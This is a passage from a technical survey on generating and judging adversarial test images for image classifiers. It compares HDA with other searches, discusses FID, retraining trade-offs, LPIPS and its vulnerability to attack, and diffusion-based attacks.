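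Ghobari and colleagues obtained better results by giving all 13 scores to a small classifier and sending uncertain cases to a person. The classifier learns from the person's answers and then reclassifies the remaining images. This reached 96% accuracy on the power-grid photographs with people labelling 19.5% of them, but the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 required people to label 48.8%. These figures count the human answers as correct, so the classifier's error rate on the images it labelled itself was about 5% for the photographs and 8% for CIFAR-10.

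A high similarity score does not make an altered image valid if the starting image was bad. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) used an image generator to make digits and then altered them until a classifier's prediction changed. Each altered digit had to stay within a pixel-distance limit and have an SSIM of at least 0.95. Human reviewers still accepted only 11 of 25 in the generator's default setting and 20 of 25 in the best one. The limits compared each altered digit with its generated original, so a malformed digit could pass if the original was also malformed, a problem that starting from natural images avoids.

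Researchers still use people alongside automatic checks. *XMutant* (2025) describes a test generator evaluated with both SelfOracle and human assessors, and *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) reports surveys of 364 people, with two assessors per image.

### HDA against other distribution-aware searches

Huang and colleagues used the validity check from Dola and colleagues to compare HDA with two other searches. The first, also from Dola and colleagues, adds the reconstruction probability to the quantity it maximises. The second picks random points among an autoencoder's compressed features and decodes them into images. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that passed the check and their average distance from the seed on a scale from 0 to 1.

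| Dataset | Search | Valid | Distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Guided by the outlier detector | 22.5% | 0.917 | 3.463 |
| MNIST | In feature space | 98.5% | 0.558 | 0.158 |
| MNIST | HDA | 99.3% | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| SVHN | Guided by the outlier detector | 11.3% | 0.811 | 125.1 |
| SVHN | In feature space | 100% | 0.252 | 111.7 |
| SVHN | HDA | 100% | 0.029 | 91.1 |

HDA and the feature-space search score almost the same on validity. They differ in distance, largely because the experiment restricted HDA to balls of radius 0.1 and 0.03 and put no such limit on the other searches. HDA also started from seeds chosen for their typical features, while the others used random seeds.

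The low validity of the outlier-guided search is puzzling. Dola and colleagues discard every test that falls below the threshold, so all of their final tests should pass their own check. Huang and colleagues may have counted the examples before this filtering, or used a different autoencoder for the check. In either case, 22.5% is a poor estimate of the validity a user would get from the complete method.

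An image can pass the validity check and still have a wrong or uncertain label. The check compares the image with the whole training set, which contains all ten digits. If a search turns a 7 into a well-formed 1, the image resembles the training data and passes, but the seed's label is now wrong and a classifier that outputs "1" is correct. If the search stops halfway, the image may resemble both digits, and neither label is clearly correct. Huang and colleagues show feature-space examples of both kinds.

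The average distance of 0.558 makes such changes plausible, since half the smallest gap between MNIST classes is 0.369. HDA's small radius makes them unlikely. A small radius therefore protects the label better than a validity check does, though a person should still look at the images.

### Looking at the worst cases

An average can hide a few bad images. If 95 examples have an SSIM of 0.98 and five have 0.60, the average is still 0.96. The tester should sort the examples by each score separately and look at the worst 20 or so on every list. For SSIM, a second list sorted by the lowest-scoring window can also help, since a small, obvious mark barely changes the score for the whole image.

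The lists should also include the images with the lowest reconstruction probability. Sorting by this score may bring unusual images to the top even if its threshold is unreliable. When several bad images share a cause, such as bright corners or noise in dark areas, the tester can change the search and run it again instead of deleting them one by one.

### What FID adds

FID cannot find these bad images because it gives one score to a whole set. The score also depends on the size of the set. If a perturbation randomly raises a feature by 1 in some images and lowers it by 1 in others, the squared difference in that feature's average will be about 0.01 with 100 images and 0.0001 with 10,000. Over the 2,048 features that FID normally uses, this adds about 20 to the score for the small set and 0.2 for the large one. Huang and colleagues used 100 seeds, so their scores are comparable with each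 other but not with scores from larger sets.

The choice of feature network can matter even more. Huang and colleagues decoded 1,000 random samples from their autoencoder's model of CIFAR-10, and the resulting artificial images had an FID of 0.285 against the training images. HDA's barely altered photographs had an FID of 65.8 against their own seeds. The artificial images can hardly be 200 times more faithful, so the two scores probably come from different feature networks.

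FID tends to fall as perturbations shrink, so it also partly measures what the search already optimised. In the comparison above, the three methods rank in the same order by FID as by distance on both datasets. A useful control is to add random noise to the same seeds at the same MSE. If the adversarial examples have a lower FID than the noisy images, perturbation size alone cannot explain the difference.

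### Retraining

After these checks, the tester adds the examples to the training data, each with the label of its seed, and trains the classifier further. Training on a wrong label can make the classifier learn a mistake.

Huang and colleagues drew 10,000 seeds according to the global distribution and used five methods to find examples around them. They then trained the original networks for 10 more rounds on the training data plus these examples. To measure robustness, they found another adversarial example around each seed and calculated how many the retrained network labelled correctly, giving more weight to common kinds of picture. All these test examples had fooled the original network, so its robustness was 0%. The table shows the results with 50,000 examples.

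| Examples from | MNIST test accuracy | MNIST robustness | SVHN test accuracy | SVHN robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.7% | 0% | 94.9% | 0% |
| PGD | 96.9% | 90.5% | 63.8% | 70.1% |
| Coverage-guided testing | 98.4% | 71.1% | 76.4% | 56.6% |
| Outlier-guided search | 97.1% | 51.1% | 72.2% | 18.2% |
| Feature-space search | 97.1% | 55.4% | 78.2% | 24.0% |
| HDA | 98.2% | 99.1% | 80.6% | 91.3% |

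HDA gave the highest robustness on both datasets. On SVHN, it also kept more test accuracy than the other methods, but the error rate on ordinary images still rose from about 5% to about 20%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often such adversarial examples occur in use. If they make up a share q of all inputs, retraining with HDA's 50,000 examples improves overall accuracy only when:

0.913q > 0.143(1 − q), so q > 13.5%

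Here 0.143 is the loss of test accuracy. With 5,000 examples, robustness was 86.9% and test accuracy 88.7%, so the break-even share falls to about 6.7%. With 500 examples, the figures were 51.2% and 93.9%, and the share is about 1.9%. Perturbations that fool one particular network are probably much rarer in ordinary photographs than any of these shares. An operator who mainly fears accidental failures would have done better not to retrain the SVHN networks, but one who expects deliberate attacks might accept the loss of accuracy.

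The loss also looks avoidable. The retrained HDA networks still labelled 94.4% of the SVHN training images correctly, so the loss was mostly in their ability to generalise to new images. The SVHN networks that Huang and colleagues trained on PGD's examples from the beginning had a test accuracy of 90.3%. The short retraining schedule may have caused much of the loss.

### A fairer test of robustness

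The robustness comparison is biased towards HDA because Huang and colleagues chose the test examples by the same local criterion that HDA uses. A network retrained on HDA's examples had therefore already trained on images very like those in the test. The feature-space and outlier-guided searches produce images much further from natural ones, some probably with wrong labels, so it is unsurprising that networks retrained on them scored low.

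Retraining and testing also shared seeds. The results with 500 examples give some idea of how much this matters. If each seed supplied five examples, as in the larger runs, the 500 came from only 100 seeds, and almost all the test examples lay around seeds not used in retraining. On SVHN, HDA led PGD by 5 points with 500 examples, compared with 21 points with 50,000. On MNIST, however, HDA led by 43 points with 500 examples (89.7% against 46.3%), so shared seeds cannot explain its advantage there.

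Another weakness is that the test examples were selected before retraining. Retraining moves the decision boundary, so a network can learn to classify the old examples correctly while new adversarial examples appear nearby. For example, a new HDA search on the SVHN networks trained with PGD's examples still succeeded on 96% of its chosen seeds.

A fairer test would divide the seeds into two groups before any search begins. The tester would retrain one copy of the network on each method's examples from the first group, with the same number of examples and the same training schedule. The tester would then run new searches against every copy, starting from the second group and using PGD, AutoAttack, HDA and a feature-space method, and people would check the labels of a sample of the images found. If the copy retrained on HDA's examples resisted only HDA's search, the retraining would have fixed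 only a narrow kind of failure.

The comparison also needs two control networks, one trained for the same time on the original data alone and the other on seeds with random noise at the same MSE as HDA's examples. The tester should also retrain a second copy for PGD, using PGD examples around HDA's chosen seeds, to separate the effect of the seeds from the effect of the quality metric. Since making a network more robust usually lowers its accuracy, the tester should compare the copies at equal test accuracy, for instance by using fewer examples for the methods that lower it more. Finally, the tester should have all the copies label new real images from the system's own cameras, including some taken in difficult light and weather, because the testing was meant to prevent failures on such images.

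## Replacing the metrics with learned measures or generative models

Testers who find MSE, PSNR and SSIM too crude can instead use a learned measure, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from an image and its seed. They can also use a generative model, which produces new images that resemble its training data, so an image can look real without staying close to a seed.

### How LPIPS compares two images

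The best-known learned measure is Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), from 2018. It runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs, usually AlexNet or VGG, and compares their activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. At each position in the image, a layer has one activation per channel, and each channel responds to a different pattern.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a version with four steps:

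1. At each position, scale the activations so that their squares add up to 1 across the channels.
2. Subtract the seed's scaled activations from the altered image's and square the differences.
3. Add up the squares over the channels and average the result over all positions in the layer.
4. Add up the averages for all layers and take the square root.

Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions. At one position, the activations are 3 and 4 for the seed and 4 and 3 for the altered image. Scaling them to unit length gives 0.6 and 0.8 for the seed and 0.8 and 0.6 for the altered image, so the squared differences add up to 0.08. If the other three positions don't change, the average is 0.02, and with only this layer LPIPS is √0.02, or about 0.14. If the altered image's activations had been 6 and 8, scaling would also have given 0.6 and 0.8, and LPIPS would be zero. LPIPS therefore depends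 on the relative sizes of the activations at each position and ignores their overall strength.

The original version also gives each channel a weight fitted to human judgments from BAPPS, a collection of small image patches. People saw an original patch and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) tested several measures on 12,227 BAPPS cases in which everyone had chosen the same copy. LPIPS with AlexNet matched people's choices in 92.4% of these cases, compared with 80.8% for SSIM and 79.7% for pixel distance, which ranks images in the same order as MSE. LPIPS had some advantage because its weights were fitted to judgments from the same collection.

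On all the BAPPS cases, including those where people disagreed, LPIPS scored 69.8% and the other two about 63%. These figures look low partly because no measure can agree with everyone when people disagree with each other. If 80% of people choose one copy, two randomly chosen people agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

### Comparing pixel changes with warps

PSNR penalises small movements too heavily to compare them fairly with faint noise. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) used LPIPS and SSIM as common scales for both. Their search could change pixel values and warp the picture by moving each pixel a short distance, adjusting both together.

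The table shows some of their results for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist the combined attack. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Largest pixel change | Largest movement | Accuracy | LPIPS × 1,000 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | none | 36.1% | 2.83 | 0.982 |
| none | 1.6 pixels | 24.3% | 5.00 | 0.964 |
| 8 levels | 0.4 pixels | 22.8% | 2.63 | 0.984 |
| 8 levels | 1.6 pixels | 9.7% | 4.13 | 0.973 |

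Allowing a movement of 0.4 pixels made the pixel attack stronger and brought its images slightly closer to their seeds on both scores. A search that can alter an image in two ways probably needs less of each. Jordan and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the comparison depends on the two scores. But SSIM penalises small movements heavily, so the combined attack's better SSIM score is fairly good evidence that its images are closer to their seeds.

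They also used LPIPS as the distance that a Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes. On every image, the attack fooled a network trained to resist pixel changes, with or without warps. Allowing warps reduced the LPIPS distance by 32% and the loss of SSIM by 36%.

Training against one kind of change gave little protection against the other. A network trained on pixel changes labelled 38.1% of images correctly under a pixel attack but 14.0% under warps. A network trained on warps labelled 0.4% correctly under the pixel attack and 23.9% under warps. A tester who searches only for pixel changes could therefore retrain a model and leave it almost as vulnerable to small distortions of shape as before.

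### Searching and training within an LPIPS limit

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the norm ball with a limit on LPIPS. Their stronger attack solves this problem:

maximise J(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

Here d is the LPIPS distance, ε is the limit, and J is the prediction loss computed from raw scores. The attack adjusts the weight λ until it finds an adversarial example within the limit. The penalty is zero anywhere inside the limit, so with a limit of 0.5, distances of 0.1 and 0.4 are both unpenalised. HDA's quality term favours the closer image at every distance. To get the closest examples with this attack, a tester would need to lower ε step by step.

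To test whether LPIPS matches what people see, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs of images from seven kinds of attack. Participants saw the two images for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and answered "same" or "different". They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. With features from AlexNet, an attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with its share of "different" answers. Even features from an untrained network correlated better with the answers than pixel distance did.

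This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare different kinds of attack. It is weaker evidence that LPIPS can rank individual candidates within one search, because the correlation uses averages for whole attacks. The participants also saw each image only briefly, so they may have missed changes that a person would notice with both pictures side by side.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained networks on examples found within an LPIPS limit. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. They used the human study to choose limits that made the attacks similarly visible. In the last column, an image counts only if the network labels it correctly under all five attacks: two kinds of pixel change, warps, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression.

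| Training examples | Unaltered images | Pixel changes (L∞) | Warps | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Limited by largest pixel change | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Limited by perturbation length | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| Limited by LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% |

The LPIPS limit gave much broader protection, although training had used none of the five attacks. It also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 11% to 27%. The network was still far from safe, since the LPIPS attack itself cut its accuracy to 2.4%. A team worried about many kinds of change might accept the extra errors, but one that only needs resistance to faint pixel noise would do better with the usual norm ball.

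### Small perturbations can fool the measure

LPIPS relies on the same kind of network as the classifiers under test, so adversarial perturbations can fool it too. Ghildyal and Liu took BAPPS cases in which a measure's ranking matched people's judgment of which of two copies was closer to the original image, then perturbed the closer copy until the measure ranked it as farther. The PGD attack could change pixel values by at most about 4 levels, and another attack could change only one pixel.

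| Measure | Rankings reversed by PGD | Rankings reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance (L2) | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

DISTS, which compares summary features over larger areas, is also a learned measure, so using a network does not by itself make a measure easy to fool with PGD. The simple formulas were also vulnerable. These attacks made a good copy score badly, whereas a search for adversarial examples would benefit from the opposite error, a good score for a visibly altered image. Gradients can be used to produce either error, but the percentages do not measure how large the second would be.

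The organisation appliedAI studied attacks that targeted a classifier rather than LPIPS. It attacked a VGG network with PGD, then added the same perturbations to other photographs, where they rarely fooled the network. The two sets of images had similar perturbations, but with VGG features their LPIPS scores differed by 0.181 on average, measured as the distance between the two score distributions. The adversarial images tended to be scored as further from their originals. With AlexNet features, the difference was only 0.005.

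Computing LPIPS with a different network from the one under test is therefore safer. This does not always help, because attacks that shift brightness between neighbouring pixels changed the scores with every network appliedAI tried. appliedAI also acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a perturbation made for one photograph may be easier to see on another.

### Steering a search and scoring its results

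A measure's errors matter more when the search uses it to select candidates. Suppose 1,000 candidates, the population size in the HDA experiments, all look equally good to people, but a measure's scores vary around the correct value with a standard deviation of 0.02. A randomly chosen candidate's score will be correct on average, but the highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 0.065 too high, because it is the one with the largest upward error. The search then breeds from that candidate and selects again.

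A gradient search can go further, since it can change the image in any way that raises the score, including ways that people would find ugly. Liu and colleagues saw this with their own scoring model. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) cites a similar problem in image restoration, where training a program to maximise a vulnerable measure can make the pictures worse or add visible artefacts.

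Scoring the finished images with a second measure gives some protection if the two measures differ enough. Ghildyal and Liu took 2,726 cases in which they had fooled the AlexNet version of LPIPS by warping the image, and added 20 steps of PGD. The resulting images also reversed 43% of the correct rankings by the VGG version of LPIPS, 26% of those by SSIM and 12% of those by pixel distance. MSE is therefore a more independent check than another version of LPIPS when LPIPS has steered the search.

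*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) takes this approach further and reports nine measures, because measures can disagree on adversarial images and an optimiser can exploit any one of them. A tester who reports this many should fix the acceptance rule in advance, because it is easy to find one score among nine that favours the preferred method.

### Measures trained to resist attack

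Researchers have also tried to make the measures harder to fool. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's image network on perturbed pictures and used the similarity of its outputs as the measure. They compared it with earlier measures on BAPPS and on NIGHTS, a set of generated images that differ in properties such as pose, colour and number of objects. The task was to choose which of two images was closer to a reference. The attack could change the reference by up to 4 levels per pixel value.

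| Measure | NIGHTS | NIGHTS under attack | BAPPS | BAPPS under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, a standard learned measure | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS, LPIPS trained on attacks | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, a network with limited sensitivity | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP, also tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

The gain on NIGHTS is impressive, but BAPPS is closer to a tester's problem because its images differ in blur, noise and similar distortions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on BAPPS, and even the best of these measures scored lower than that under attack.

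Croce and colleagues trained the network to give almost the same output when pixel values change by up to 4 levels. This makes the measure harder to fool but probably also less able to tell faint perturbations apart. MSE may therefore be more useful for ranking candidates in searches within a small norm ball, while a robust learned measure is better suited to larger changes.

Gushchin and colleagues' measure, BiRQA, keeps more low-level information. Its small network combines maps of SSIM, local contrast, colour differences and local texture at four resolutions. During training, some images remain unperturbed and serve as anchors. Training penalises the network if an attack pushes another image's score above or below those of the anchors closest to it in human-rated quality.

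These attacks are meant to raise the score of a distorted image, and a wrongly high score is the error that matters in a steered search. On a standard collection of distorted photographs, the special training raised the rank correlation with human ratings under four new attacks from between 0.30 and 0.57 to between 0.60 and 0.84. Even with this training, the measure is clearly less reliable under attack. It scores about 15 full high-definition images a second, so half a million candidates of that size would take more than nine hours.

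### Searching the inputs of a generator

A generative model turns a list of numbers, z, into an image, G(z). The space of all such lists is called the latent space. The search changes the list instead of the pixels:

maximise J(G(z)) over z

In an autoencoder, the decoder serves as G, and the encoder can produce a starting list from a real photograph. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to make images from random numbers by competing with a second network trained to distinguish its images from real ones. With a diffusion model, the search can adjust the image slightly each time the model removes some noise. With white-box access, the tester can follow the classifier's gradient back through the generator. Without it, a genetic algorithm can mix and mutate the lists, as HDA does with pixels.

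If the generator is good, small changes to its input z alter the shape of a digit or the angle of a car and rarely add random speckle. The images look realistic because of what the generator has learned about the training images, which MSE and LPIPS do not measure.

SINVAD was an early testing tool of this kind. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, argue that a tester should search only among realistic images. Their tool searches an autoencoder's latent space for images near the boundary between two of a classifier's labels. It can also find pairs of labels that the classifier tends to confuse. When they deliberately mixed up labels in the training data, the tool revealed the fault sooner than the standard test set did.

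More than 500 people judged whether each of 800 images looked like either of two classes, making 18,000 judgments in total. They found SINVAD's images more confusing than those from other methods and took longer to judge them. Kang and colleagues conclude that the latent space matches human perception, because images that confuse the network also confuse people. But images without a clear true label are a drawback for finding adversarial examples, and Riccio and Tonella also found that SINVAD often changed the label.

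### A recent search with a diffusion model

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, start from a particular object, such as one corgi or one pair of shoes, instead of a single photograph. Like the interpretation of MSE given earlier, their method treats distance from a seed as a probability distribution:

p(adversarial image) ∝ p(image fools the classifier) × p(image is close to the seed)

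For the last factor, Zhang and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on many pictures of the object. An image now counts as "close" if it is a likely picture of that object, so the pose, viewpoint and background can change.

The method begins with five or six photographs. An image generator expands these into a more varied set of about 30, and the diffusion model trains on that set. The attack then generates ten candidates, steering them towards a chosen wrong label. The cautious variant selects a candidate that only just receives that label, and the aggressive one selects the candidate with the highest score for it.

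Each method in the table produced 780 images to fool a ResNet-50 classifier, using 26 objects and 30 wrong labels. Five people voted on whether each image showed the same object as the original. ProbAttack, the earlier version of the method, trains on one photograph, and DiffAttack alters a photograph inside a diffusion model.

| Method | Success rate | Judged the same item | Preparation per object | Time per image |
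|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based, cautious | 97.8% | 0.97 | 8 h 20 min | 75 s |
| Concept-based, aggressive | 97.8% | 0.88 | 8 h 20 min | 75 s |
| ProbAttack | 59.2% | 0.80 | 20 min | 75 s |
| DiffAttack | 84.2% | 0.76 | none | 12 s |

The cautious variant kept the object recognisable far more often than DiffAttack did and had a higher success rate. However, for 30 images of one object, it takes about 18 minutes per image, including preparation. That is practical for a few important objects, such as a particular road sign, but not for thousands of ordinary seeds.

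The voters did not judge whether the images could be real photographs, and their instructions told them to accept added or missing accessories. An image can pass the vote and still contain a faint pattern tailored to the classifier, because the classifier guides every step of the generation. Other networks gave the chosen wrong label to at most 0.3% of the cautious variant's images, which suggests that the errors are quite specific to ResNet-50. However, this figure leaves out any images to which the other networks gave a different wrong label.

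### What the tester gives up

A generator doesn't limit how much each pixel changes, so the true label can change too, as it did in the feature-space search that was compared with HDA. The tester must then rely on the generator and on human checks. Stutz and colleagues used a separate generator for each class, but even then a generator for sevens can produce a shape that people read as a one.

Diffusion attacks can also add parts of the wrong class to the picture. Zhang and colleagues note that the attacks that transfer best to other networks often do this. If a picture of a dog contains something like a goldfish, the answer "goldfish" may be partly right.

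Generative models also make it harder to find the cause of a failure. With a pixel search, the tester can subtract the seed image from the result to see exactly what changed. A generated image may differ from the original photograph everywhere, and an autoencoder alters a picture before the search starts, usually by blurring it. The tester should therefore run the classifier on the unmodified reconstruction first. If the classifier already gets that wrong, the failure may come from the blur.

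A generator can also miss kinds of images that are rare in its training set. If the set has few night scenes, the search will probably find few failures on them, even if the generator's daytime images are realistic.

### Choosing a measure

LPIPS requires an extra network run for each candidate, although the seed's features can be computed once and reused. If the LPIPS network is about as large as the classifier, this roughly doubles the computation in a genetic search. The network may also need retraining for small images, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The gradient of LPIPS is available even when the classifier is a black box, because the tester has full access to the LPIPS network.

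| Option | Cost | Gradient | What it misses | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Very low | Simple, and zero at the seed | Where the change falls and whether it looks natural | Ranking faint pixel changes in a small norm ball |
| PSNR | Very low | Very steep near the seed | The same as MSE | Reporting results and setting limits in decibels |
| SSIM | Low | Available, but uneven between flat and textured areas | Noise near strong edges, some colour changes | Keeping local patterns, as a check on MSE |
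| LPIPS | One network run per image | Through the measure's network | Perturbations that fool its features | Comparing different kinds of change, scoring finished images |
| Generator | Training, then seconds or minutes per image for diffusion models | Through the generator, or a black-box search | Rare pictures, changes of label | Finding failures far from existing photographs |

A tester can also combine these options. A generator can supply new seeds in poses or settings that the existing photographs lack, and people can label them before the search begins. The tester can then run a pixel search with MSE to look for failures in a small norm ball around each seed that the classifier labels correctly. Finally, the tester can sort the results by LPIPS, computed with a different network from the classifier, so that people look at the most doubtful images first.
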